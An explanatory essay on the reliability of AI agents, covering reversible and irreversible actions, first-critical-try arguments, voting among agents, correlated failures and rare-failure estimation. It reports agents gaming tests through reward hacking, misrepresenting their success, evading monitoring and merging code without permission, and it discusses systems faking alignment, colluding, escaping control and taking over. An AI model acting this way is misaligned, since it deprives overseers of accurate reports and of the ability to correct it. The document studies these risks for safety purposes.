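| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idempotent | The action doesn't change the outside world | Reading a file | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it | Undoing it usually costs little |
| Compensable | No exact reversal exists, but a later action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee | Someone has to pay for the compensation |
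| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for it, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting unique data that has no backup | The agent can't fully meet the new instructions |

Programmers usually call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that leave the world unchanged.

They conclude that no planning method can remove the losses in the last two rows once an agent has acted. This follows almost directly from the definitions. A more capable model may be less likely to send the wrong email, but it can't unsend one. Only changes to the tools or the order of work, such as adding a way to cancel a booking or leaving the irreversible steps until last, make a wrong action easier to undo.

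The classes can also help determine how far back an agent should go when instructions change. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the most efficient choice is to return to the point just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. Suppose an agent has researched venues, booked one for Friday and sent invitations, and the user then moves the event to Saturday. The agent should keep the research, which is still useful, but cancel the booking and continue from there.

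Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. It is easy to calculate before a job starts, but it can mislead because it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine tools for reading files and one for making payments has a ratio of 90%, whether it makes one payment a month or a thousand a day. The ratio also treats a booking that someone can cancel for a small fee the same as a permanent deletion.

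### What else decides whether a repair succeeds

An action's class can change after the agent has taken it. *Revisable by Design* lists a settled financial transaction as irreversible, but someone may be able to cancel the transaction before it settles. Whether a repair succeeds depends on the action, but also on who is allowed to make the repair, how long it remains possible, and what others have done in the meantime.

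An agent that is allowed to do something often isn't allowed to undo it. For example, an agent that can delete customer records may have no access to the backups, because it could otherwise delete those too. Someone with access then has to be available and convinced that restoring the data is right. Some repairs also need help from outside the company. A company can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but it usually can't take the money back itself.

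The time available for a repair has to cover noticing the failure, deciding what to do and doing it. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days and checks its records for wrongful deletions every 90 days. If deletions are spread evenly over the period, only a third will be less than 30 days old when the company finds them. The other two thirds were reversible when they happened but no longer are. Keeping backups for 90 days would solve this even if the agents became no more reliable.

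The number of agents affects how hard a failure is to repair, as well as how likely one is, because restoring a shared database also erases other agents' work. If the company with 10,000 agents restores its whole database to its state six hours earlier, it erases about 250,000 actions, nearly all of them correct. With one agent, it would erase about 25. Refunds sent during those hours will still have reached customers' bank accounts, but the restored database has no record of them, so agents may pay them again. The company could instead reverse only the bad action if it has a log of what each agent did and nothing else depended on the result.

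The company therefore has some control over ρ. If it protects its backups, for example, deletion moves into the low-stakes setting, where the company can make mistakes and learn from them.

### Whether a first critical failure leaves any chance to learn

The largest disagreement about irreversible failures concerns AI systems much more capable than today's. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) argues that humanity isn't on course to make such systems safe "on the first critical try". A try is critical if failing at it would kill everyone, so researchers wouldn't have the unlimited retries they normally get in science. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that success is impossible in principle.

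*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) develops the argument through space probes, which engineers can't physically reach after launch. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive an update to fix the mistake, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that a way of correcting errors can itself fail, and then the original problem returns in full. A company has the same problem if its agents can alter its backups.

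The loss of the Mars Observer probe illustrates the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes over 11 months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had learned a great deal from earlier missions and could test parts in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

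One reader of the post objected that the two losses are quite different, since more careful checks on Earth could have caught the Viking error before NASA sent the update. This seems right, and it weakens the Viking case as evidence that some problems can't be found in advance. But it doesn't affect the point about repair, because NASA still couldn't recover the lander.

Most of Yudkowsky's critics accept that there may be a critical try but dispute how much people can learn before it. Comments on the post quote several of them. Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects them to learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Other commenters reply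 that Yudkowsky never denied that people can learn something from such failures, and that the question is whether they will learn enough.

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) points out that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, but that this matters only if the failure is reasonably likely. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned, but has little reason to worry because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. For Carlsmith, a core part of the worry about AI is that developers may be unable to practise this way, for instance because the systems actively work against attempts to find out what they want.

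Yudkowsky has illustrated the difficulty with rough numbers. In his example, 24 things change between the conditions in which failure is survivable and those in which it isn't. Developers see early signs of 12 changes and deliberately test for another 6, but miss the remaining 6. Yudkowsky concludes that if a third of their solutions then fail, everyone dies.

That conclusion depends on whether all the safeguards have to work or one is enough. If there are three, each with a two-thirds chance of still working, and they fail independently, the chance of success is 30% when all three are needed and 96% when one is enough. Independence is doubtful, though, because a single unforeseen change could defeat all three, such as a system learning to recognise when people are watching it. Testing in safer conditions is most informative when nothing in the system is trying to pass the test.

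*Putting up Bumpers*, an Anthropic essay on early artificial general intelligence, is more hopeful. It proposes that developers give top priority to safeguards that would let them notice and correct a misaligned system, even if they can't reliably build an aligned one. In Christiano's terms, this is meant to keep ρ low for as long as possible. The approach fails if the first serious misbehaviour also disables the safeguards.

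A company that delegates ordinary work faces a milder version of the problem. If an agent destroys the company, its managers can't use the lesson, but other companies can. Each company should still treat this as a risk it can't learn about from its own experience.

Carlsmith also thinks people should try to make sure that no AI agent can ever disempower humanity by itself, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. But if people rely on other agents to stop it, all the agents together may be able to take over if they coordinate. Cutting off their communication might prevent that, but agents could also seize power separately at around the same time, for example because a war gave all of them an opening. If two agents escape human control within days of each other, people may be unable to contain them, even if they might have managed with six months between the escapes by dealing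 with the first agent before the second escaped.

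## Theory: when agents that vote or check each other reduce the risk

Engineers have long built reliable computers out of unreliable parts by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Suppose there are two possible answers, each run has a probability p of giving the wrong one, and the runs fail independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two runs fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail:

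3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.01, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability 0.000298. It fails about 34 times less often than a single run, at three times the cost.

Agents can vote on a proposed action in the same way. If one action in a million is catastrophic, the invented company expects about one catastrophe a day. If three agents voted on every action and failed independently, it would expect one about every 900 years.

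### What a shared cause does to a vote

Now go back to p = 0.01 and suppose that a tenth of it comes from a common cause. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.001 and defeats the vote whenever it does. Otherwise each agent has about a 0.009 chance of failing by itself. The chance of a wrong majority is then

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

The improvement over a single agent falls from 34-fold to 8-fold, and adding voters barely helps:

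| Number of voters | Chance of a wrong majority if failures are independent | If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives this floor for the general case. As the number of voters grows, the failure rate falls only to the rate of the failures they share. This matters more when failures are rarer to begin with. If a tenth of the company's one-in-a-million failures had a common cause, the company would expect a catastrophe about every ten days instead of every 900 years.

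Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem holds that a majority of independent voters, each right more than half the time, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that real voters aren't independent, and prove a more modest theorem in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

Correlation between voters doesn't always limit how far voting can reduce errors. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that there is a limit only if shared circumstances sometimes make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. If they only make voters somewhat less reliable, enough votes still overcome the errors. Correlation does make extra voters much less useful, though. With a correlation of 0.1 between voters, the vote share of a thousand voters is only about as steady as that of ten independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive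 and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.53 to 0.97, between repeated answers from one model.

Some impressive claims about voting assume that agents fail independently. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the company Lyzr, report that voting among up to 13 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, cuts errors to 3.4 per million actions. They calculated that figure from the formula for independent failures. But they also put the correlation between errors from different model families at about 0.08, and at that level their own bound for correlated errors allows about 4,000 errors per million. The correlation would have to be below one in 10,000 for that bound to guarantee 3.4 per million.

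How an orchestrator collects votes also affects the result. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers in three teams, whose leaders can pass on either the count of votes or only the majority verdict. If they pass on the counts, the orchestrator can add them up and get the same result as a direct vote of all nine, which is wrong 0.09% of the time if each worker independently errs 10% of the time. If they pass on only the verdicts, the error rate rises to 0.23%, because four wrong votes can beat five right ones if two fall in each of two teams.

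### Christiano's reliability amplification

Three computers calculating a sum can compare results because there is one right answer, but three agents deciding how to reply to a customer may produce different replies that are all fine. For this harder case, Christiano proposes reliability amplification, which adds discussion and a different kind of vote.

Christiano supposes that each agent has a small probability ε (epsilon) of being bad, in the sense that it may work against the others. The procedure for a single decision has three steps:

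1. Three agents discuss what to do.
2. Each agent proposes an action.
3. Each agent approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the one with the most approvals wins. A random draw settles ties.

Suppose ε is 1%. All three agents are good 97% of the time, and the group then chooses well. Two or more are bad 0.03% of the time, and Christiano treats those cases as lost. Exactly one is bad the remaining 2.9% of the time. If the group picked a proposal at random in those cases, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the total chance of failure would be about 1%, the same as with one agent. Nearly all the benefit therefore has to come from two good agents defeating one bad agent.

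Approval voting lets two good agents outvote a bad one without proposing the same thing. If each good agent approves both its own proposal and the other's, those proposals get two approvals each and the bad one gets only its author's. If one good agent mistakenly approves the bad proposal too, all three tie and the bad one wins a third of the time. If both make that mistake, the bad proposal wins outright.

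When the good agents never make this mistake, the group fails only if two or more agents are bad, and the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε². Christiano regards this as roughly the best case. If a lone bad agent still wins one time in ten and ε is 1%, the failure rate is about 0.32%, a threefold improvement. Making ε smaller hardly changes that factor, because most of the remaining failures come from a single bad agent.

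### What the good agents need

For voting to reduce the risk, the good agents must be able to recognise good answers. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks among the hundred at random. If agents can't recognise good answers that differ from their own, they can't tell the bad answer from the rest, and no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. An extension of the jury theorem to approval voting has a similar condition. According to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), this result, by Everaere and colleagues, assumes that voters are more likely to approve the right option than any wrong one.

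For voting or checking to reduce the risk, no agent can be far more capable than the others. If each agent has a small chance ε of being bad, a group of three has about a 3ε chance of including at least one bad agent. If that agent is much cleverer than the other two, it may persuade them to do something harmful whose danger they can't see. At worst, the group is about three times as dangerous as one agent alone. A company that adds one very strong model to a panel of weak ones may therefore be giving that model control of the vote.

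Jobs that take many steps need a shared plan. Suppose three agents each work out how to move customer records to a new system, and the group adopts the first step of one agent's plan. If only that agent knows what should come next, the group depends on that agent, and voting on later steps offers little protection. Christiano proposes that the agents agree on a plan that any of them could continue, which takes more than a vote on each action.

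Discussion also uses up time that the agents could have spent thinking about the problem, and Christiano wasn't sure that the group could make up for this. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* studies the related choice between adding voters and letting one agent think longer. In its illustrative example, an agent with a small thinking budget fails 16% of the time, and no amount of extra thinking gets that below 8%. With enough voters, a vote among agents with small budgets does better than one agent thinking longer if less than about half of the voters' failures come from a common cause. Otherwise, the single agent does better.

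### Whether voting can keep pace with splitting

Christiano wanted to alternate between splitting work among agents, which makes the system more capable but less reliable, and voting, which makes it more reliable but less capable. The plan works only if one round of splitting and voting improves both capability and reliability.

If a vote reduces a failure rate of ε to 3ε², it can more than offset the failures added by splitting a job, provided ε starts out small. Suppose splitting a job ten ways multiplies the failure rate by about ten. Starting from 1%, a vote lowers the rate to 0.03% and splitting raises it to 0.3%, which is still below 1%. A second cycle of voting and splitting brings it to about 0.03%. In this example, the failure rate shrinks with every cycle if it starts below about 3% and grows if it starts higher.

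If a vote only divides the failure rate by a constant, the cost in ability matters too. Christiano's condition is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Here splitting the work adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while each round of voting subtracts Δ from its ability and divides its failure rate by R. Suppose Δ′ is 6 units, R′ is 10, Δ is 2 units and R is 3. Cancelling the tenfold increase in failures takes about 2.1 rounds of voting, which lower ability by 4.2 units. Each cycle of splitting and voting therefore leaves the system about 1.8 units more capable and no less reliable.

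Christiano thought this condition was plausible but far from certain. It also assumes that each round of voting works as well as the last. Failures with a common cause break that assumption, because if the common cause gets them past one vote, it will get them past the next one too.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that voting can keep pace in favourable conditions. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. A separate agent call handled each move, and the system kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead. If each vote is wrong with probability p and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the chance that it wins is

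1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes leaves about a one-in-970,000 chance of getting any given move wrong. That is too high, because the chance of at least one wrong move in the whole puzzle would be 66%. A lead of four lowers that chance to about 1%. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model whose error rate was nearer one in 1,000. With a lead of three, it completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

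The errors weren't fully independent even there. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced these shared errors. The puzzle also met Christiano's conditions unusually well, which work such as maintaining customer records rarely does. Every move had one right answer, every agent received the same strategy, and an agent needed to know only the previous move and the positions of the disks to continue.

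### Inputs that fool every copy

Reliability amplification deals with random failures, where another copy of the agent would probably have done better. It doesn't help with inputs that make nearly every copy fail. For example, a customer's complaint might contain a sentence that leads any copy of the model to publish private data, and three copies reading it would then vote to publish.

*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for three voters whose chance of failing, P, depends on the input. The majority fails with a probability equal to the average of 3P² − 2P³ over all inputs. Consider three agents that each fail 1% of the time overall:

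| How the agent's failures are spread | Chance that a majority of three copies fails |
| --- | --- |
| It fails 1% of the time on every input | 0.03% |
| It always fails on one input in 100 and never on the others | 1% |
| It fails 90% of the time on one input in 90 and never on the others | 1.08% |

In the last row, voting slightly raises the failure rate, because a majority of three fails on the bad inputs 97% of the time. A company can't distinguish these cases from a single average failure rate, but it could by running the same agent many times on each test input.

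Using different models helps only if they fail on different inputs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that failed tended to choose the same wrong answer.

Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the problem of making bad inputs rarer. He would measure success by how hard it is to find a bad input, since an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. Voting hardly makes bad inputs harder to find if all the voters read the same text.

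Christiano proposed preventing any one agent from reading the whole input. Suppose a certain three-word phrase makes the model fail. A separate copy of the model could handle each word and answer questions about it, while other copies worked out what the sentence meant without seeing the phrase. An attacker would then have to get the agents to produce the phrase themselves, which is probably harder than typing it into a complaint form. Christiano later concluded that this method can't work by itself, though he still found the general approach plausible.

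### Checking a proposal instead of voting on it

An agent can also check another's proposal without making one of its own. Aksu shows that a checker's approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by β/α, where β is the share of correct proposals the checker approves and α is the share of wrong ones. This assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of how the first agent came up with the proposal.

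Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong, and a checker approves 99% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. About 0.1% of the proposals it approves will be wrong. A second, equally accurate checker whose errors are independent of the first's would reduce this to about 0.01%. But each checker also rejects 1% of right proposals, so in a company taking a million actions a day, each would hold up about 10,000 good ones.

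Adding more checkers also has limits. Aksu proves that checkers working from the same evidence can't collectively do better than the best decision that evidence allows. If a summary doesn't mention whether a folder has a backup, ten agents reading it won't find out, but an agent that queries the backup system will. So for a dangerous action, consulting a new source of information can be more useful than adding another checker with the same evidence.

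Requiring unanimous approval is stricter than a majority vote. If three agents each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three wrongly approve an action only once in a million cases. If a tenth of their failures are shared, this rises to about once in a thousand, almost the same as for a majority vote of nine agents.

The agents can also pass doubtful cases to a person. Aksu includes a standard rule for this, which is to act only if the chance of being wrong is below the cost of holding back divided by the cost of a mistake. If an employee's review of a deletion costs $3 and a wrong deletion costs $30 million, agents should go ahead alone only when the chance of being wrong is below one in 10 million. Agreement among three copies of a model is unlikely to justify that much confidence.

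### Layers of safeguards with the same weakness

Safety researchers often hope that several imperfect safeguards will together give good protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in only one in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases, the same as a single safeguard, if they always fail together.

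Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Three train a system on feedback, which comes from people in RLHF, from another AI system in RLAIF, and from a supervisor weaker than the system in weak-to-strong training. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification builds stronger systems from weaker ones, with a person dividing up the tasks. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things but not act.

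For each technique, they judged which of seven conditions could make it fail:

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, possibly debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early on to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
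| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong training, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three feedback methods need few extra resources and fit easily into current training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Using all three together therefore probably adds much less protection than using three methods that fail independently. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since debate may expose a system that fakes good behaviour and representation engineering avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. Both could still fail if good behaviour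 in training doesn't carry over beyond it.

These are two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory and don't support with measured failure rates. The table doesn't show how likely each condition is, so we can't use it to estimate the chance that two techniques fail together. Two techniques that share no listed weakness could also fail together for an unlisted reason. Some entries are debatable even by the paper's own account. For example, the table doesn't count faked good behaviour and collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but according to the text, agents working on different subtasks may be prone to both.

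Dung and Mai also leave out safeguards, such as monitoring, that limit the harm a badly behaved system can do. A company that uses another firm's model has more control over these safeguards than over how the model was trained, and the safeguards may fail for different reasons.

### Voting before the action

Three computers can finish a calculation before comparing results because the calculation changes nothing outside them. But if three agents each carry out a deletion before comparing results, each has already had a chance to delete the wrong thing. With independent failures and a p of 1%, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is about 3%, three times the risk with a single agent. If the agents vote on proposals first and a program carries out only the winner, the chance is 0.03%, 34 times lower than with a single agent.

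Making an action safe to repeat solves only part of the problem. Patel and colleagues call for this when their agents use outside tools. It can stop five agents from paying the same refund five times, but it can't help if the first agent deletes the only copy of the records.

The voters shouldn't have permission to delete anything, or any one of them could skip the vote. The facts they voted on also have to remain true until the action is taken. Suppose three agents correctly approve deleting a duplicate file, but another agent deletes the original before the program that carries out the vote can act. The program would then destroy the only remaining copy with unanimous approval, unless it locks both files from the start of the vote until the deletion or checks that the original still exists just before it acts.

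## Measurements: how often models fail, and how often they fail together

To use the formulas for agents and votes, a company needs to know how often its agents fail catastrophically and how often they fail together. Researchers have measured both rates for ordinary mistakes, such as wrong refunds and wrong exam answers. Catastrophic failures are much harder to measure, because a good agent may take millions of actions without one.

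### How often agents break rules and cheat

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings. The paper used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

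Each model attempted every task five times. It also worked through versions with reworded instructions, failing tools or different data formats. From the results, Rabanser and colleagues calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of the same task go the same way |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions |
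| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. It rose much less than accuracy over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

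Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the metrics work. If an agent succeeds in a share s of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2s − 1)²

An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect consistency score of 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five. If a better model succeeds in four of the five, the score drops to 0.36. Scoring this way makes some sense, since a company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails but can't easily plan around occasional failures. But it means newer models may fail less often than older ones even if consistency has improved slowly.

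Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. In their example, an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. If safety made up a quarter of the score, that 1% would lower the total by only a quarter of a percentage point, and a slight gain in consistency could cancel it out. They treat safety as a separate constraint so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety.

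But their safety score has a similar weakness. To calculate it, they multiply the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that makes a minor billing error in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that exposes private data in 1% of tasks, although the company can repair only the billing errors.

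The newest models broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But each model had only 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks), far too few to show whether an agent does something disastrous once in a million actions. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

Some agents cheat far more often than they commit serious violations. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task, for example by finding a way to pass a check with code that doesn't work. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, cheating rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2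 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

These aren't rates of catastrophic failure, since someone who notices a faked result can usually discard it and have the work redone. The scenarios also gave agents an opportunity to cheat, which most actions don't. But if each of the invented company's 10,000 agents had one such opportunity a day, about 80 would cheat each day at the lowest rate and 6,280 at the highest. Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to 0% for this reason, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

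Cheating can also turn a recoverable failure into an unrecoverable one. For example, if one agent falsely reports that it has made a backup and another later deletes the records, nobody can restore them.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% an agent seriously evaded monitoring. Some agents added code to the main version of a project without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. These figures come from real work rather than invented scenarios, but they are rates per session, and a session may include many actions. Programmers can also usually remove unauthorised code if they find it before it does damage.

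### What a clean test record can show

Suppose an agent completes N trials without a catastrophic failure. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

The chance of a clean record is 5% when Np is about 3, and it would be lower if p were higher than 3/N. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that p is below 3/N.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures a day in a million actions at that limit |
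| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

The true rate may be far below the limit. An agent that never fails and one that fails once in 10,000 actions will both probably pass a test of 100 actions, so passing doesn't distinguish them.

If one trial fails, the company would need about 4.7 million trials instead of three million to show that p is below one in a million. If it fixes the fault instead, it has a different agent and has to start counting again. It also has to start again whenever it switches to a new model.

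The trials also have to resemble the real work. Running ten tasks a thousand times each gives 10,000 results, but they may reveal nothing about an eleventh task. If every folder in the test has a backup, the test can't show what an agent does when it finds a folder without one. And someone has to recognise the failures. If its checks catch only half of all catastrophic actions, the company needs six million clean trials to support a limit of one in a million.

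Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long NASA would have to test a flight system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

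Agents are easier to test in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies without buying thousands of aircraft computers. With enough computing power, it could run 300 million trial actions in weeks. The expensive part would be building a realistic copy of its systems and determining whether each action did harm.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from a falling failure rate. They took a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six versions as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once about 17 bugs had been removed. But each bug was rarer than the one before, so it took longer to find. Finding the last bug would take about 42 years, even if the tests ran 1,000 times faster than the program did in use.

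### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A model can seem safe because nobody has asked it the same question often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

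Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the rate of such rare answers with fewer attempts. They changed the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. Suppose half of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimated rate for the original model is one half divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would probably produce no harmful ones.

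In their tests, this method was as accurate as random sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many answers. But it needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one request may therefore be badly wrong for a similar one.

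Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from small tests to larger deployments. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would respond harmfully, even if it never did. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries.

The rule is easiest to see with round numbers. Suppose the most dangerous query among 100 has a one-in-10^8 chance of getting a harmful response, and the most dangerous among 1,000 has a one-in-10^4 chance. Ten times as many queries has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the most dangerous query among 10,000 has a one-in-100 chance, and the most dangerous among 100,000 has a one-in-10 chance. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

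Jones and colleagues turn each probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for extreme events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line for many kinds of data.

The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the right probability in 86% of cases. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. The method also gave good forecasts for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's answers may not match what it would do as an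 agent.

For the invented company, a tenfold error could be the difference between a 31% and a 97% chance of catastrophe within a year. The company takes 365 million actions a year, but Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to work at larger scales but haven't shown it. They also didn't study what happens when the queries in deployment differ from those in the test.

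The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, wants to estimate rare failures by analysing a network's internal structure, without having to find an input that causes one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines a network whose actions are catastrophic only when they are extreme in 20 particular ways at once. If the internal features responsible for each are active on 1% of inputs, the chance that all 20 are active is

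(1/100)^20 = 10^−40

Sampling could not measure a probability that small. But the calculation assumes the features are independent. If the same unusual input activates all 20, the chance could be as high as 1%. A useful method would have to find such connections inside the network.

The organisation reported that its structural methods had not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had compared the two on small language models. The structural methods did beat plain random sampling there, according to the summary of a talk on the work, *Low probability estimation*.

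The Alignment Research Center has since had more success with simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that estimated a network's average output without running the network, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation that random sampling needed for the same accuracy. The advantage was even larger for rare outputs. With about as much computation as N random samples would take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

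But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and training creates the kind of structure that the method can't yet handle. Large language models have billions of parameters, while the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes a trained network with only 432 for which even matching random sampling would count as a major breakthrough.

All of these methods need a way to recognise a catastrophic output. The Alignment Research Center assumes that a detector exists but says it doesn't know how to build one that is good enough. The problem is harder for agents because the detector would have to examine the company's systems, including its backups, as well as the model's output.

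### Whether different models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, Helm. Whenever two models got the same question wrong, the researchers checked whether both had picked the same wrong answer.

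| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | How often two wrong models gave the same answer | Rate if they had picked wrong answers at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third data set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The errors of two typical models from different companies, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65.

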